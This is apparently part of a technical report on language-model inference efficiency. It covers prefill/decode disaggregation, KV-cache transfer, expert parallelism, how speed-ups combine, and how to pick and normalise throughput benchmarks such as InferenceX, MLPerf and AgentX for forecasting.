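*DistServe* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2024) measured the throughput lost when one chip does both prefill and decode, using A100 chips, a 13-billion-parameter model, 512-token prompts and 64-token answers. It found the highest request rate at which 90% of requests met set limits on the time to the first token and the time per token after that. A chip that did both stages served 1.6 requests per second, while a chip that did only prefill handled 5.6 and one that did only decode handled 10. Two prefill chips and one decode chip could therefore serve 10 requests per second together, or 3.3 per chip, which is 2.1 times the rate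 of a chip that did both stages.

This rate is called goodput. Unlike throughput, it excludes late answers. Zhong and colleagues accept that sharing chips is cost-effective if a provider only wants to maximise total tokens. The serving multiplier holds each user's token speed fixed, but to measure the gain from disaggregation properly, a forecaster must also hold the wait for the first token fixed. Otherwise a system could appear to improve just by making users wait longer for their answers to begin.

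In tests on 32 A100s with chatbot, coding and summarising tasks, DistServe handled up to 7.4 times as many requests as the shared-chip systems of the time. Splitwise, another system from 2024, separated the stages in the same way. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the system behind the Kimi chatbot, which handled 75% more requests under real workloads and up to 525% more in some simulations. The 75% figure is more useful for a trend, but separate pools account for only part of it, since Mooncake also stores KV caches in the servers' ordinary memory and on their disks.

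### Setting the ratio of the two pools

The two pools have to process requests at the same rate. If prefill runs ahead, caches pile up in front of the decode chips, and if it falls behind, the decode chips sit idle. The balance is:

prefill chips per decode chip = requests per second per decode chip / requests per second per prefill chip

Average throughput per chip across both pools is the decode pool's throughput per chip divided by one plus the ratio of prefill chips to decode chips. In the DistServe example, that ratio is 10/5.6, or about 1.8, which rounds to two prefill chips for each decode chip.

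A widely quoted result needs the same calculation. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* reports that SGLang, an open-source serving engine, ran DeepSeek R1 at 26,000 input tokens and 13,000 output tokens per second per GB200 chip. The first figure is for chips that only do prefill, and the second is for chips that only do decode. Suppose the same rates held for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. A prefill chip would handle 3.25 requests per second and a decode chip 13, so the provider would need four prefill chips for each decode chip. Averaged over all five chips, output would be 2,600 tokens per second per chip, a fifth of the quoted figure. With 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the provider would need one prefill chip for every two decode chips, and the average would be about 8,700. Both results are only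 illustrations, because actual rates vary with request length.

The best ratio also depends on how fast users expect their tokens. In *Beyond the Buzz*, Mitra, Borkar and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) simulated hundreds of thousands of set-ups. For DeepSeek R1, 3.5 prefill chips per decode chip worked well at the slowest speeds and 0.5 at the fastest. Fast decoding needs small batches, so each decode chip finishes fewer requests and needs fewer prefill chips to supply it. A provider that kept either ratio at all speeds would lose much of the benefit. DistServe monitors its traffic and recalculates the ratio when the pattern shifts. Recalculating takes seconds, and reloading the weights takes minutes.

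### Moving the KV cache

After prefill, the system must send the KV cache to the decode pool. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) notes that this happens once per request, and that the decode pool must have room for the caches of all requests in progress. Each pool also needs its own copy of the weights.

Zhong and colleagues give the example of OPT-66B, an older model whose cache for a 512-token prompt is about 1.13 gigabytes. Ten such requests per second require a link of about 90 gigabits per second. Many AI clusters have 800-gigabit links between servers, but the DistServe test cluster had only 25-gigabit links, so the researchers put the prefill and decode chips for the same layers of the model in the same server, where the links are much faster.

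Newer models have much smaller caches. Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so its cache per token is about a sixtieth the size of OPT-66B's. Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 accounts for a factor of two in that reduction. In the worked example, a 72-chip rack takes about 1 millisecond to prefill each request, so each chip would send out roughly 4 gigabytes of cache per second. Erdil puts the network bandwidth of an H100 cluster at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, more than ten times that rate.

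Mitra and colleagues reach the same conclusion for DeepSeek R1. A system can send each layer's cache while it computes the next layer, which hides most of the delay. Longer prompts make the delay easier to hide, because prefill time grows faster than cache size. When answers are short, decode chips finish requests sooner and have to receive new caches more often, so the delay is harder to hide.

### Chunked prefill or separate pools

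Chunked prefill, which Epoch AI assumes in its estimate, instead processes pieces of each prompt alongside decode steps on the same chips. If this overlap were perfect, chunked prefill would always match or beat separate pools on throughput. The table compares the two designs at the same speed per user, using Epoch AI's uncalibrated times for Kimi K2.6.

| Tokens per second, each user | Chunked prefill, tokens per second per rack | Separate pools, tokens per second per rack | Share of racks doing prefill |
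|---|---|---|---|
| 935 | 374,000 | 273,000 | 27% |
| 767 | 667,000 | 400,000 | 40% |
| 381 | 667,000 | 572,000 | 57% |

Separate pools do worse here because the prefill racks underuse their memory bandwidth and the decode racks underuse their arithmetic capacity. Disaggregation can only do better in practice because real overlap is far from perfect.

One reason is that prefill and decode can share only some of their work. Epoch AI explains that prompt chunks and decode tokens can share a pass through the layers that apply the same weights to every token, but their attention calculations have to run separately. This makes little difference with 8,000-token prompts but matters more with longer ones. Chunking also adds memory traffic, because each chunk has to read the caches of all the earlier ones. By Zhong and colleagues' count, a prompt cut into 16 chunks requires 136 chunk reads instead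 of 16. Small chunks slow prefill down, and large ones leave little room for decode tokens in the same pass. Finally, shared chips have to split the model the same way for both stages, even if prefill and decode would run best with different splits.

The better design depends on which delays users will tolerate. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?*, simulated a 70-billion-parameter Llama on 32 A100s with 12 requests arriving per second. The table gives the share of requests that met both time limits.

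| Limit for first token | Limit per later token | Shared chips | Separate pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 60 milliseconds | 7% | 98% |
| 5 seconds | 250 milliseconds | 97% | 42% |
| 6 seconds | 100 milliseconds | 16% | 50% |

With shared chips, every chip can work on new prompts, so first tokens arrive quickly but later ones arrive slowly. Separate pools delay first tokens but produce later ones quickly. Neither setup does well under the balanced limits in the last row. Zuo and colleagues' hybrid, which lets both kinds of chip do some of the work of each stage, raised goodput by up to 77% under similar limits.

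Studies agree less about the effect of the workload. Mitra and colleagues find that disaggregation helps most with long prompts, short answers and models above about 10 billion parameters. Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, partly agree. Their simulation gives gains of up to 1.82× for AI agents, whose prompts are long, against 1.29× for ordinary chat. But when they simulated commercial GPUs on a fixed hourly budget, separate pools did better for all eight models when prompts were a hundredth the length of the answers, for four when the lengths were equal, and for seven when prompts were a hundred times as long. The results at equal lengths ranged from 0.01× to 2.64×. The 0.01× probably means that the search failed to find a workable set-up for that model, so these simulations are weak evidence for any particular multiplier. Measured serving frontiers that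 include both designs are a better guide, because a provider can use whichever works better for its traffic.

### Wide expert parallelism

Engineers who serve a mixture-of-experts model from separate pools usually also spread its experts over many chips, so that each chip stores only a few. This is called expert parallelism, or wide expert parallelism when it involves dozens of chips.

For example, a model might have 256 experts per layer and use eight of them for each token, with each chip serving 64 users. On eight chips, each chip stores 32 experts and, if tokens spread evenly, each expert handles 16 tokens per step. On 64 chips, each chip stores four experts and each expert handles 128 tokens. Each chip does the same amount of expert arithmetic as before but reads only an eighth as many expert weights. It also has more memory left for KV caches.

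Expert parallelism adds communication, since the system has to send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. Erdil shows why this requires less communication than tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix over several chips and combines their partial results after each multiplication. With expert parallelism, the data for a token that uses eight experts goes to at most eight chips, however many chips there are. The volume of communication per token therefore stops growing once there are more chips than active experts, although messages may take longer to arrive.

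Disaggregation makes expert parallelism easier to run. LMSYS explains that DeepEP, a communication library for expert parallelism, has one mode designed for high throughput in prefill and another for low latency in decode. A system that runs both stages together can't use both modes.

Part of the gain depends on hardware. Mitra and colleagues find that disaggregated serving improves as more chips share fast links, because decode can then spread experts across more chips. A GB200 rack links 72 chips this way, compared with eight in an ordinary server. A forecaster therefore needs comparisons of racks and servers, such as those from the industry benchmark MLPerf, before attributing the whole gain to software.

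### Why the gains do not multiply

Suppose decode takes up a share *f* of a system's time and becomes three times as fast, while prefill stays the same. The new total time is 1 − *f* + *f*/3 of the old one, so:

total gain = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/3)

Epoch AI's estimate that speculative decoding raises overall throughput by 1.6–2× is based on decode running about 3× as fast at a fixed batch size. By this formula, decode must have taken about 56–75% of the time before the speedup. That range is plausible for the Kimi rack. If its two stages took turns, decode would take 75% of the time with about 350 users and 56% with about 1,100.

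The formula extends to any number of stages. The overall speed-up is the reciprocal of the total you get by dividing each stage's share of the time by its own speed-up and adding the results. With *f* at 60%, the formula gives the following.

| Improvement | Gain on its own | Gain after decode is already 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Decode 3× as fast | 1.67× | |
| Decode a further 2× as fast | 1.43× | 1.20× |
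| Prefill 2× as fast | 1.25× | 1.50× |

Two improvements to the same stage of serving give a smaller combined gain than the product of their separate gains, because the first leaves less time in that stage for the second to save. The combined gain exceeds the product when the improvements are to different stages. Multiplying published gains can therefore give too low or too high an estimate, but the estimate is usually too high because quantised weights and speculation both mainly help decode.

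The formula works when the stages run one at a time. It also works for separate pools, with *f* as the share of chips doing decode, if the provider moves chips to prefill after decode speeds up. It fails for well-overlapped chunked prefill, where speeding up whatever is not the bottleneck gains nothing.

Quantisation and speculation also interfere with each other during decode. Speculation needs spare arithmetic capacity, and with 16-bit weights the A100 in the earlier example has none left at about 153 tokens. Reading 4-bit weights takes a quarter of the time, so the limit falls to about 38 tokens if the arithmetic still runs at 16 bits.

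With 32 users and three-token drafts, each pass checks 128 tokens and yields 2.95 per user, as in the earlier speculative decoding example. Ignoring the time spent on drafting and reading caches, quantising the weights alone makes decode 4× as fast, and speculation alone makes it 2.95× as fast. Together they give only about 3.5×, rather than the product of 11.8×, because the arithmetic for 128 tokens takes more than three times as long as reading the quantised weights. The provider would do better to switch speculation off and keep the 4×. If the activations were also quantised to 4 bits and the chip's arithmetic ran four times as fast as a result, the full 11.8× would be possible. So the precision of the activations largely determines how much speculation can add to quantisation.

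Precision also changes the benefit of disaggregation. Forys and colleagues simulated a finer split that runs attention and the feed-forward layers (which include the experts) on separate chips within both prefill and decode. With custom chips and very long prompts, this split's gain for GPT-OSS rose from 1.80× to 2.43× when precision dropped from 16 to 4 bits. The gain fell from 1.92× to 1.29× for GLM-4.6, and from 1.41× to 0.85× for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is worse than no split. A single constant factor for disaggregation therefore can't fit all three models.

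### Adding features one at a time: the Kimi K2.5 test

NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* shows how gains add up on a real system. NVIDIA ran a 4-bit version of Kimi K2.5 on 24 GB200 chips and replayed an hour of simulated coding-agent traffic, with contexts of about 200,000 tokens. The baseline used shared chips and assigned requests in rotation. NVIDIA then added EAGLE-3 speculative decoding, and then cache-aware routing, which sends a request to chips that already hold the cache for its earlier turns. The last step added both disaggregation and offloading, which moves idle caches to other memory.

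| Configuration | Requests at once | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second per chip | Gain over previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chips, requests in rotation | 8 | 105 | 1,700 | |
| + EAGLE-3 | 24 | 95 | 4,000 | 2.4× |
| + cache-aware routing | 24 | 85 | 4,400 | 1.1× |
| + disaggregation and offloading | 32 | 130 | 5,400 | 1.2× |

All the figures are approximate readings from a plot. The total gain is about 3.2×, and EAGLE-3 seems to account for most of it, though that impression depends heavily on how NVIDIA set up the comparison.

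In the step that added EAGLE-3, the number of simultaneous requests tripled and users got slower service, so part of the 2.4× gain came from trading speed per user for throughput. In the last step, users got tokens about 1.5 times as fast as before. If the full system were slowed to 85 tokens per second, it could probably serve more requests, and the gain from the last step would look larger. The total gain is also conservative, because the final system is faster for each user than the baseline.

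The gain credited to each feature also depends on the order in which features are added. In the table of stage speed-ups above, doubling prefill speed gives a 1.25× gain if it comes first and 1.5× if it comes second. If NVIDIA had added disaggregation before EAGLE-3, each might have received a different share of the same total. A fair division would require testing many more of the 16 possible combinations of the four features. NVIDIA tested four, and those tests can't separate disaggregation from offloading.

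The baseline already used 4-bit weights and an optimised serving engine, so none of the measured gain comes from quantisation. An 8-bit baseline would have given a larger total. A provider that already had EAGLE-3 and cache-aware routing would have measured only 1.2×.

The throughput figures also seem to include input tokens. In the final configuration, 32 requests at 130 tokens per second each produce at most 4,160 output tokens per second, or about 173 per chip, far below the reported 5,400. The ratios between the four configurations are still informative because all four replay the same traffic, but the absolute figures do not belong in a series of output tokens per chip.

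### How much headroom remains

The gap between real systems and the hardware's stated limits gives a rough ceiling on further gains. Epoch AI measured this gap by fitting three parameters of its theoretical model to 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The fitted values were the 30% bandwidth efficiency and 5-millisecond delay per step used earlier, and an arithmetic speed of 65% of the chips' stated maximum.

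With these corrections, the estimate for a GB200 rack falls from 640,000 output tokens per second (the article also gives 610,000) to 400,000. So with the same model, chip, number format and drafting method, perfect software could raise throughput by about 1.5–1.6×. This is close to 1/0.65 because Epoch AI assumes ordinary speeds, at which the provider can use large batches and arithmetic becomes the main limit.

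The remaining gain is probably less than 1.6×, because chips rarely reach their full stated arithmetic speed on large matrix multiplications. If they reached 85% of that speed, the remaining gain would be about 1.3×. If serving software improved by 2× a year, it would use up even the full 1.6× in about eight months.

There is more room for improvement at higher speeds. In the earlier example of 870 users with 4-bit weights and no speculation, a decode step takes 9.3 milliseconds with Epoch AI's corrections, about seven times the 1.3 milliseconds it would take if memory bandwidth were the only limit. The fixed 5 milliseconds make up more than half of the 9.3 milliseconds.

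Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in this calibration. It fits one value for each parameter, although chips and set-ups differ. The 30% for bandwidth includes time that chips spend sending data to one another, so better software could not necessarily recover the other 70%. Before calibration, the model overestimated measured throughput by a factor of five on average, and by less in the high-throughput runs. The largest runs used far fewer chips than the 72-chip rack to which Epoch AI applies the results, so the 1.6× is an extrapolation from smaller systems.

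The estimate also describes a system that is already well optimised, so providers still on something like NVIDIA's baseline have more to gain by catching up. The ceiling assumes that every prompt is new. Prefill accounts for two-thirds of the arithmetic in the uncorrected Kimi formula, so reusing the cache for the entire prompt would triple the arithmetic limit. Coding agents resend much of their earlier context at each turn, so the reference workload needs to specify how much of each prompt the system has already processed.

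### Erdil's theoretical frontier

Erdil estimates the frontier from the hardware up instead of fitting it to benchmark runs. For each combination of batch size, number of chips and way of splitting the model, the time per token is:

time per token = communication and start-up delays + the larger of data-movement time and compute time

The model assumes that an H100 sustains 70% of its stated arithmetic speed and 75% of its stated memory bandwidth.

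At high speeds, the delays make up most of the time per token. Erdil counts four exchanges between chips per layer, each with a base delay of about 6.8 microseconds, plus about 4 microseconds to start each calculation. For a model with 80 layers, these delays total about 3.5 milliseconds per token, not counting the time spent reading weights. Epoch AI fitted its estimate of 5 milliseconds to different hardware and a different model, but the two figures are close enough to suggest that this delay is real.

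Because adding chips lengthens these exchanges, there is a fastest possible speed. In a simplified version of the model, with *L* as the basic communication delay for one pass through all the layers and *M* as the time one chip would need to read all the weights:

shortest time per token ≈ 3 × *L*^(2/3) × *M*^(1/3)

Halving the bits per weight halves *M* but raises the top speed by only 26%, while halving the communication delay raises it by 59%. Under the fuller model, Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights and speculative decoding reaches at most 189 tokens per second per user on 24 H100s, and DeepSeek-V3 reaches at most 215 on 14 H100s.

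Quantisation lowers cost more than it raises top speed. At the set-ups Erdil expects providers to choose, going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights cuts the cost of a million Llama 3 70B tokens from $0.70 to $0.37, and 4-bit weights cut it to $0.23. The speed each user gets also rises, from 83 tokens per second with 16-bit weights to 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit.

This frontier is a limit only for the techniques that the model includes. Erdil found that the leading provider of Llama 3 70B was faster at its price than the frontier allowed without speculative decoding, and concluded that the provider must be using speculative decoding or something similar. Erdil also assumes standard communication software with a fixed base delay. Engines such as TileRT aim to reduce delays of this kind, so better software may remove part of the limit.

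### Limits that new models can move

Some ceilings hold only as long as the reference model stays the same.

| Limit | With the model and chip fixed | What a new model design can change |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per token | About two operations per active parameter, plus attention | Fewer active parameters |
| Reading the weights | Total parameters times bytes per parameter, shared by the batch | Fewer parameters, or training that tolerates fewer bits |
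| Reading the KV cache | Grows with context length and the number of users | A smaller cache per token |
| Delays between chips | Layers times exchanges per layer | Fewer layers, or layers whose parts run in parallel |
| Tokens per pass | How often the main model accepts drafts | Prediction layers trained with the model |

The cache shows how large these changes can be. Mistral Large 2, a conventional model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context and no speculation, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache for each output token. Erdil calculates that on H100s rented at $2 an hour, this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. Larger batches don't reduce this cost, because every user has a separate cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token, which cuts the cost to about $1.

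Layer design matters most for speed. Google's PaLM models ran attention and the feed-forward step of each layer in parallel, which can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two. In Erdil's simplified formula, this increases speed by 59%, the same gain as halving the delay of every link.

Disaggregation also lets model designers use a different model for each stage. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes a system in which a smaller, pruned model processes the prompt and the full model writes the answer. The two models were trained together so that the full model can use the smaller one's cache directly. Using a pruned model for both stages hurt scores badly on several tests, including graduate-level science questions and coding. The saving from the smaller model depends on separate prefill chips, but it also requires a second model and joint training, so it belongs under model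 efficiency.

Splitting an existing model more finely offers less on today's chips. In Forys and colleagues' GPU simulations, running attention and feed-forward layers on separate chips, without also separating prefill from decode, never beat ordinary shared serving. With very long prompts, splitting the work four ways did no better than separating prefill and decode for six of the eight models. Attention and feed-forward layers need different balances of memory and arithmetic, but the search chose the H100 for almost every stage. The four-way split did better with simulated custom chips designed for each stage, and any such gain would count as a hardware improvement.

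## Choosing throughput data

Most of the tests described so far compare configurations at a single date, so they can't show how fast serving improves. To measure a trend, a forecaster needs results from several dates for one model on one chip, at a known speed per user and a known level of accuracy. Few public sources provide all of this, because their publishers mainly want to help buyers compare chips.

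### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis launched InferenceX in October 2025 under the name InferenceMAX. In *InferenceMAX™*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) explain that the benchmark keeps a set number of requests in progress on a server, then repeats the test with other numbers of requests and other ways of splitting the model. It uses three combinations of input and output length: 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out for chat, 1,024 in and 8,192 out for reasoning, and 8,192 in and 1,024 out for summarising. The prompts are random tokens, so the system can't save work by reusing the cache from an earlier prompt. Prompt lengths vary between 80% and 100% of the stated figure, so an "8,192-token" prompt averages about 7,400 tokens.

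The tests originally ran every night. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, there are now too many combinations for that, so a test reruns only when its configuration changes, for example after a software release. A flat stretch in the data may therefore mean only that nobody reran the test. SemiAnalysis keeps old results in a publicly downloadable database and charts trends at a fixed interactivity, interpolating between measured points. This makes InferenceX the best public source for fitting a trend, but its history is short. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX API reference* mentions results from 29 September 2025 and gives no indication of much earlier ones.

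Each row in the database has one column for prefill chips and another for decode chips. In some disaggregated results from before 6 December 2025, both columns give the size of the whole system. Adding them would count every chip twice, halve the calculated throughput per chip, and show a false doubling when compared with later results. The database also stores throughput per chip directly, which avoids the problem.

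Engineers from NVIDIA and AMD help tune the configurations, so the results show what experts can achieve rather than what a typical provider gets. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that the configurations mainly follow public recipes for standard software releases. But some of AMD's best results come from ATOM, its own serving engine, which they say most AI labs don't want to use in production because it lacks many features. A forecast of the world's output should probably exclude those results until more providers use ATOM.

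### MLPerf Inference

The industry consortium MLCommons publishes MLPerf Inference twice a year. Chip makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results for peer review. For DeepSeek-R1, the model must reach at least 99% of its 16-bit score on a fixed set of 4,388 questions. This requirement helps in measuring the serving multiplier because submitters can't gain speed by letting accuracy fall below that threshold.

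MLPerf measures throughput at up to three points instead of along a whole frontier. The offline scenario has no latency limit. The server scenario for DeepSeek-R1 allows 2 seconds for the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later one, or at least 12.5 tokens per second per user. The interactive scenario allows 1.5 seconds and 15 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens per second per user.

The rules also limit which software gains count. In the interactive scenario, MLCommons (2026) prohibits submitters from retraining or quantising the layers that draft tokens for speculative decoding. Providers can do both, so MLPerf results may leave out part of the gain from better drafting.

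DeepSeek-R1 entered MLPerf in version 5.1 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*, 2025), so it had appeared in only three rounds by version 6.1. Llama 2 70B has been in the benchmark longer, and MLCommons reports that its median score doubled in the year between versions 4.0 and 5.0, while its best score rose 3.3-fold. Companies submitted results on newer chips in the later round, so neither increase measures software improvement alone. Three or even six rounds are also too few to fit a precise trend, so MLPerf is more useful for checking a growth rate estimated from InferenceX than for estimating one.

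### MLPerf Endpoints and AA-AgentPerf

MLCommons created a second benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, partly because two rounds a year can't keep up with new models and software. Its test program sends requests to any model through a web address, at varying levels of load (MLCommons, 2026). Companies can submit results at any time instead of waiting for the next round. The same program can test commercial cloud services, but it can't measure from outside how many chips are serving its requests, so the provider has to report that number.

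Endpoints draws its frontiers as steps instead of interpolating, because a system may never reach the speeds between two measured points. The steps avoid overstating throughput to buyers, but they can mislead forecasters. Suppose, using the uncorrected Kimi K2.6 formula from earlier, that a company has measured the rack at only two speeds: 374,000 tokens per second in total at 935 per user, and 667,000 at 767 per user. At 800 per user, the step gives 374,000, although the formula gives about 610,000. If the company later adds a measurement at 800, as Endpoints encourages, throughput there appears to rise 1.6-fold with no change in the system. A forecaster should therefore compare throughput only at speeds close to measured points in both the earlier and the later tests.

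Its workload has also changed. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported a version 0.7 result for DeepSeek-R1, while NVIDIA (2026) reports version 1.0 results for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on coding and business tasks. Version 1.0, with results from November 2026, checks the model's tool calls during the speed test and separately tests whether the model can still fix software bugs. The design is good, but the results are too recent to fit a trend to them.

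Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and the services that sell them, has a hardware benchmark for agents called AA-AgentPerf. Its *Testing inference at all system scales* describes tests of throughput, latency, cost and power on systems from a single server to a cluster. Such results can be used to measure a trend only if the company tests the same chip and model repeatedly with the same workload and speed targets.

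| Source | Who runs the tests | Speeds covered | Accuracy | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceX, fixed prompts | SemiAnalysis | Whole frontier | Separate checks | Since September 2025, updated when configurations change |
| MLPerf Inference | Chip makers and cloud companies | Up to three limits | Minimum score | Twice a year; DeepSeek-R1 since September 2025 |
| MLPerf Endpoints | Chip makers and cloud companies | Measured points on the frontier | Checks on tool calls and coding | Rolling; version 1.0 since November 2026 |
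| Commercial API speeds | Outside testers | Whatever speed the provider offers | Often unknown | None per chip |

### Why API speeds mislead

Many websites measure how fast commercial APIs (services that let programs send requests to a model) return tokens. These speeds are easy to collect for many models and providers, but they are a poor substitute for throughput data because they measure interactivity. When a provider changes its batch size, interactivity and throughput per chip usually move in opposite directions.

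Two Endpoints results for Kimi K3, both from NVIDIA, show how much the two measures can differ. The newer system uses NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, and its results are provisional.

| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 46 | 1,294 |

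The GB300 system is 12% faster for each user but produces about a 28th as many tokens per chip as Vera Rubin. Because Vera Rubin is a much newer chip, it can sustain a similar speed with 32 requests per chip instead of one. A customer would see only the speed in the third row and could not infer the difference in throughput from it.

The same thing can happen on identical chips, as in the Kimi K2.6 example, where a rack with fewer users served each one faster but produced far fewer tokens. A provider that loses customers could rise in a speed ranking, since fewer requests mean smaller batches. It could also fall in the ranking after improving its software, if it used the whole gain to serve more people.

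Throughput also depends on hardware. Quilici and colleagues found that NVIDIA chips ran Qwen3.5, a large open model, with more than 20 times the performance of AMD chips at 90 tokens per second per user, even with the same serving engine. An outside tester usually can't tell which chips served a request, so a change of chip supplier could be mistaken for a large software improvement.

Accuracy varies for similar reasons. Providers can serve the same open model in different number formats, and the earlier tests of Llama-3.1-8B showed that 4-bit formats can lower a model's scores. Moonshot AI released K2 Vendor Verifier to compare other providers' versions of its Kimi K2 model with its own service, especially in how they call tools.

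Software faults can harm output quality more than quantisation does. Quilici and colleagues describe a disaggregated system running the SGLang engine that put reused parts of the KV cache in the wrong places. In a test that hid facts in a 127,500-token prompt, the system retrieved 2 of 128 correctly. After engineers fixed the fault, which a speed test alone would not have detected, it retrieved all 128.

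API speeds are useful here only because they show what interactivity customers get, which helps a forecaster decide where on the serving frontier to measure throughput.

### Normalising a table of MLPerf results

Dividing total throughput by the number of chips may not make results comparable. NVIDIA publishes a table of the best MLPerf results on its chips. The figures below are for DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf version 6.0.

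| System | Chips | Offline, total tokens per second | Offline, per chip | Server, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack | 72 | 486,141 | 6,752 | 4,668 |
| B200 server | 8 | 58,582 | 7,323 | 6,462 |
| B300 server | 8 | 70,326 | 8,791 | 7,552 |
| GB300 racks | 288 | 2,494,310 | 8,661 | 5,400 |

The forecaster first has to choose a scenario. The offline figures come from systems with no limit on delays, so they describe bulk processing at best. The server figures are closer to a chatbot's requirements, although 12.5 tokens per second is near the bottom of the range suggested earlier. The choice matters because throughput per chip is lower in the server scenario than in the offline one, by 12% on the B200 server and 38% on the GB300 racks.

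The offline results also come from different submitters, with NVIDIA submitting those for the GB200, B300 and GB300 and the cloud company Nebius submitting the one for the B200. The server scenario is better for comparing the B200 and B300, because Nebius submitted both results in the same round and with the same number of chips. The B300's 17% lead there comes mostly from better hardware, including more memory. If a forecaster put the B200 first in a series and the B300 second, the serving multiplier would include that 17%.

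The GB200 rack's offline throughput is 8% lower per chip than the B200's, even though both belong to the same generation of NVIDIA chips. This gap is harder to interpret because different companies tuned the two systems and had to spread the model over very different numbers of chips. It doesn't show that the GB200 is a slower chip, or that linking 72 chips together reduces efficiency. In version 6.1, Microsoft Azure submitted a 288-chip GB200 system that came within 2% of the best B200 server, so the original gap probably had more to do with the set-up than with the chip.

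Other workloads can reverse the order. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of the same model with 8,192-token prompts. Below 90 tokens per second per user, the GB200 rack produced tokens at a clearly lower cost than any 8-chip server, but above that speed a B200 server was cheaper. MLPerf's questions and speed limits test a different part of the trade-off between speed and cost.

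Results are also hard to compare across rounds because NVIDIA's table lists a different set of submissions each time. In the version 6.1 table, the B300's server throughput appears to drop 26%, from 7,552 to 5,557 tokens per second per chip. NVIDIA's software did not get slower; the earlier result came from an 8-chip Nebius system and the later one from a 16-chip Cisco system. Of the four systems above, only the GB300 can be compared directly over time, because it had the same submitter and number of chips in both rounds.

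### When the workload changes

Chatbot conversations were once reasonably representative of most inference. Much of it now comes from coding agents, which read files, run commands and call the model again after each step. According to vLLM (2026), OpenAI reported in June 2026 that its coding agent Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined.

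SemiAnalysis responded with AgentX, a second InferenceX workload, and released version 1.0 in August 2026. *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes how the company recorded 393 sessions of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company removed the text but kept the length and timing of each request, and a record of which requests began with the same tokens. The benchmark fills the requests with artificial text that has the same pattern of repetition, then replays them.

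| | Fixed prompts (8k in, 1k out) | AgentX |
|---|---|---|
| Input per request | Up to 8,192 tokens | 142,000 tokens (median) |
| Output per request | 1,024 tokens | 444 tokens (median) |
| Reuse of cached input | None, by design | Often above 90% |
| Time between requests | None | Recorded pauses, with long idle periods shortened |
| Draft tokens accepted | As many as pass on random text | Fixed at rates measured on real prompts |

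These differences change which parts of the system limit throughput. If 95% of a 142,000-token input is already in the cache, the system processes only 7,100 new tokens, slightly fewer than in a full-length fixed prompt. But each decode step reads a cache about 18 times as long. If the cached share falls from 95% to 90%, the number of new tokens doubles. Software that finds and keeps caches therefore has a large effect on AgentX, but it doesn't help with random prompts that share no text.

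On the same recorded sessions, a change in what AMD's ATOM kept in memory raised the share of input it could reuse from 5.6% to 96%. A change to SGLang raised output throughput by 27% on a heavily loaded AgentX test because the software no longer had to prepare new code for almost every request length. Fixed prompts would show little or none of either gain. Conversely, Quilici and colleagues describe a faster calculation routine that gained 2.3% on fixed prompts, and warn that normal variation in agent sessions can hide a gain of that size.

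Some AgentX throughput gains also make users wait longer. A change to SGLang's scheduling raised output throughput by 141% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds. A forecaster who holds that wait fixed can't count the full 141% gain.

Even the unit can change with the workload. For example, vLLM charts its AgentX results in total tokens per dollar, including input. With the median lengths above, output makes up about 0.3% of the total, compared with about 11% for a full-length fixed prompt. Processing cached input takes far less work than generating new text, so a series that switched from fixed prompts to AgentX could show a very large rise in total tokens even if output per chip fell. The forecaster should use output tokens throughout, or count new input, cached input and output separately.

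The two workloads should be kept as separate series. If someone has run both on the same chip, model and software version, the ratio between the results can convert the level of one series to the other, but not the growth rate, because software may be improving faster for agents than for short prompts. Chances to measure this ratio are becoming rarer because SemiAnalysis has stopped featuring the 8,192-token test for Qwen3.5, although the old results remain available.

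AgentX's workload isn't perfectly constant either. Each run lasts a fixed time, so a faster system gets through more of the sessions and may receive a slightly different mix of requests. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median input was 88,000 tokens, compared with 142,000 in the full dataset. SemiAnalysis also publishes dated versions of the recorded sessions, along with a link that always leads to the newest one, so only results from the same dated version belong in one series.

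### A minimum record for each data point

Forecasters can avoid most of these errors by recording the conditions of each test along with its throughput. The table lists what to record, using Nebius' server result for the B200 in MLPerf version 6.0 as an example.

| Field | What to record | Nebius example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the test ran, or failing that, when the result appeared | April 2026 |
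| Model | The exact release | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Precision | Bits for weights, activations and KV cache | Not in NVIDIA's table |
| Chip | Type and memory | B200, 180 GB |
| Software version | Engine and release, and whether speculative decoding and disaggregation were on | TensorRT; no further details |
| Workload | Input and output lengths, and share of input in the cache | MLPerf's 4,388 questions, server scenario |
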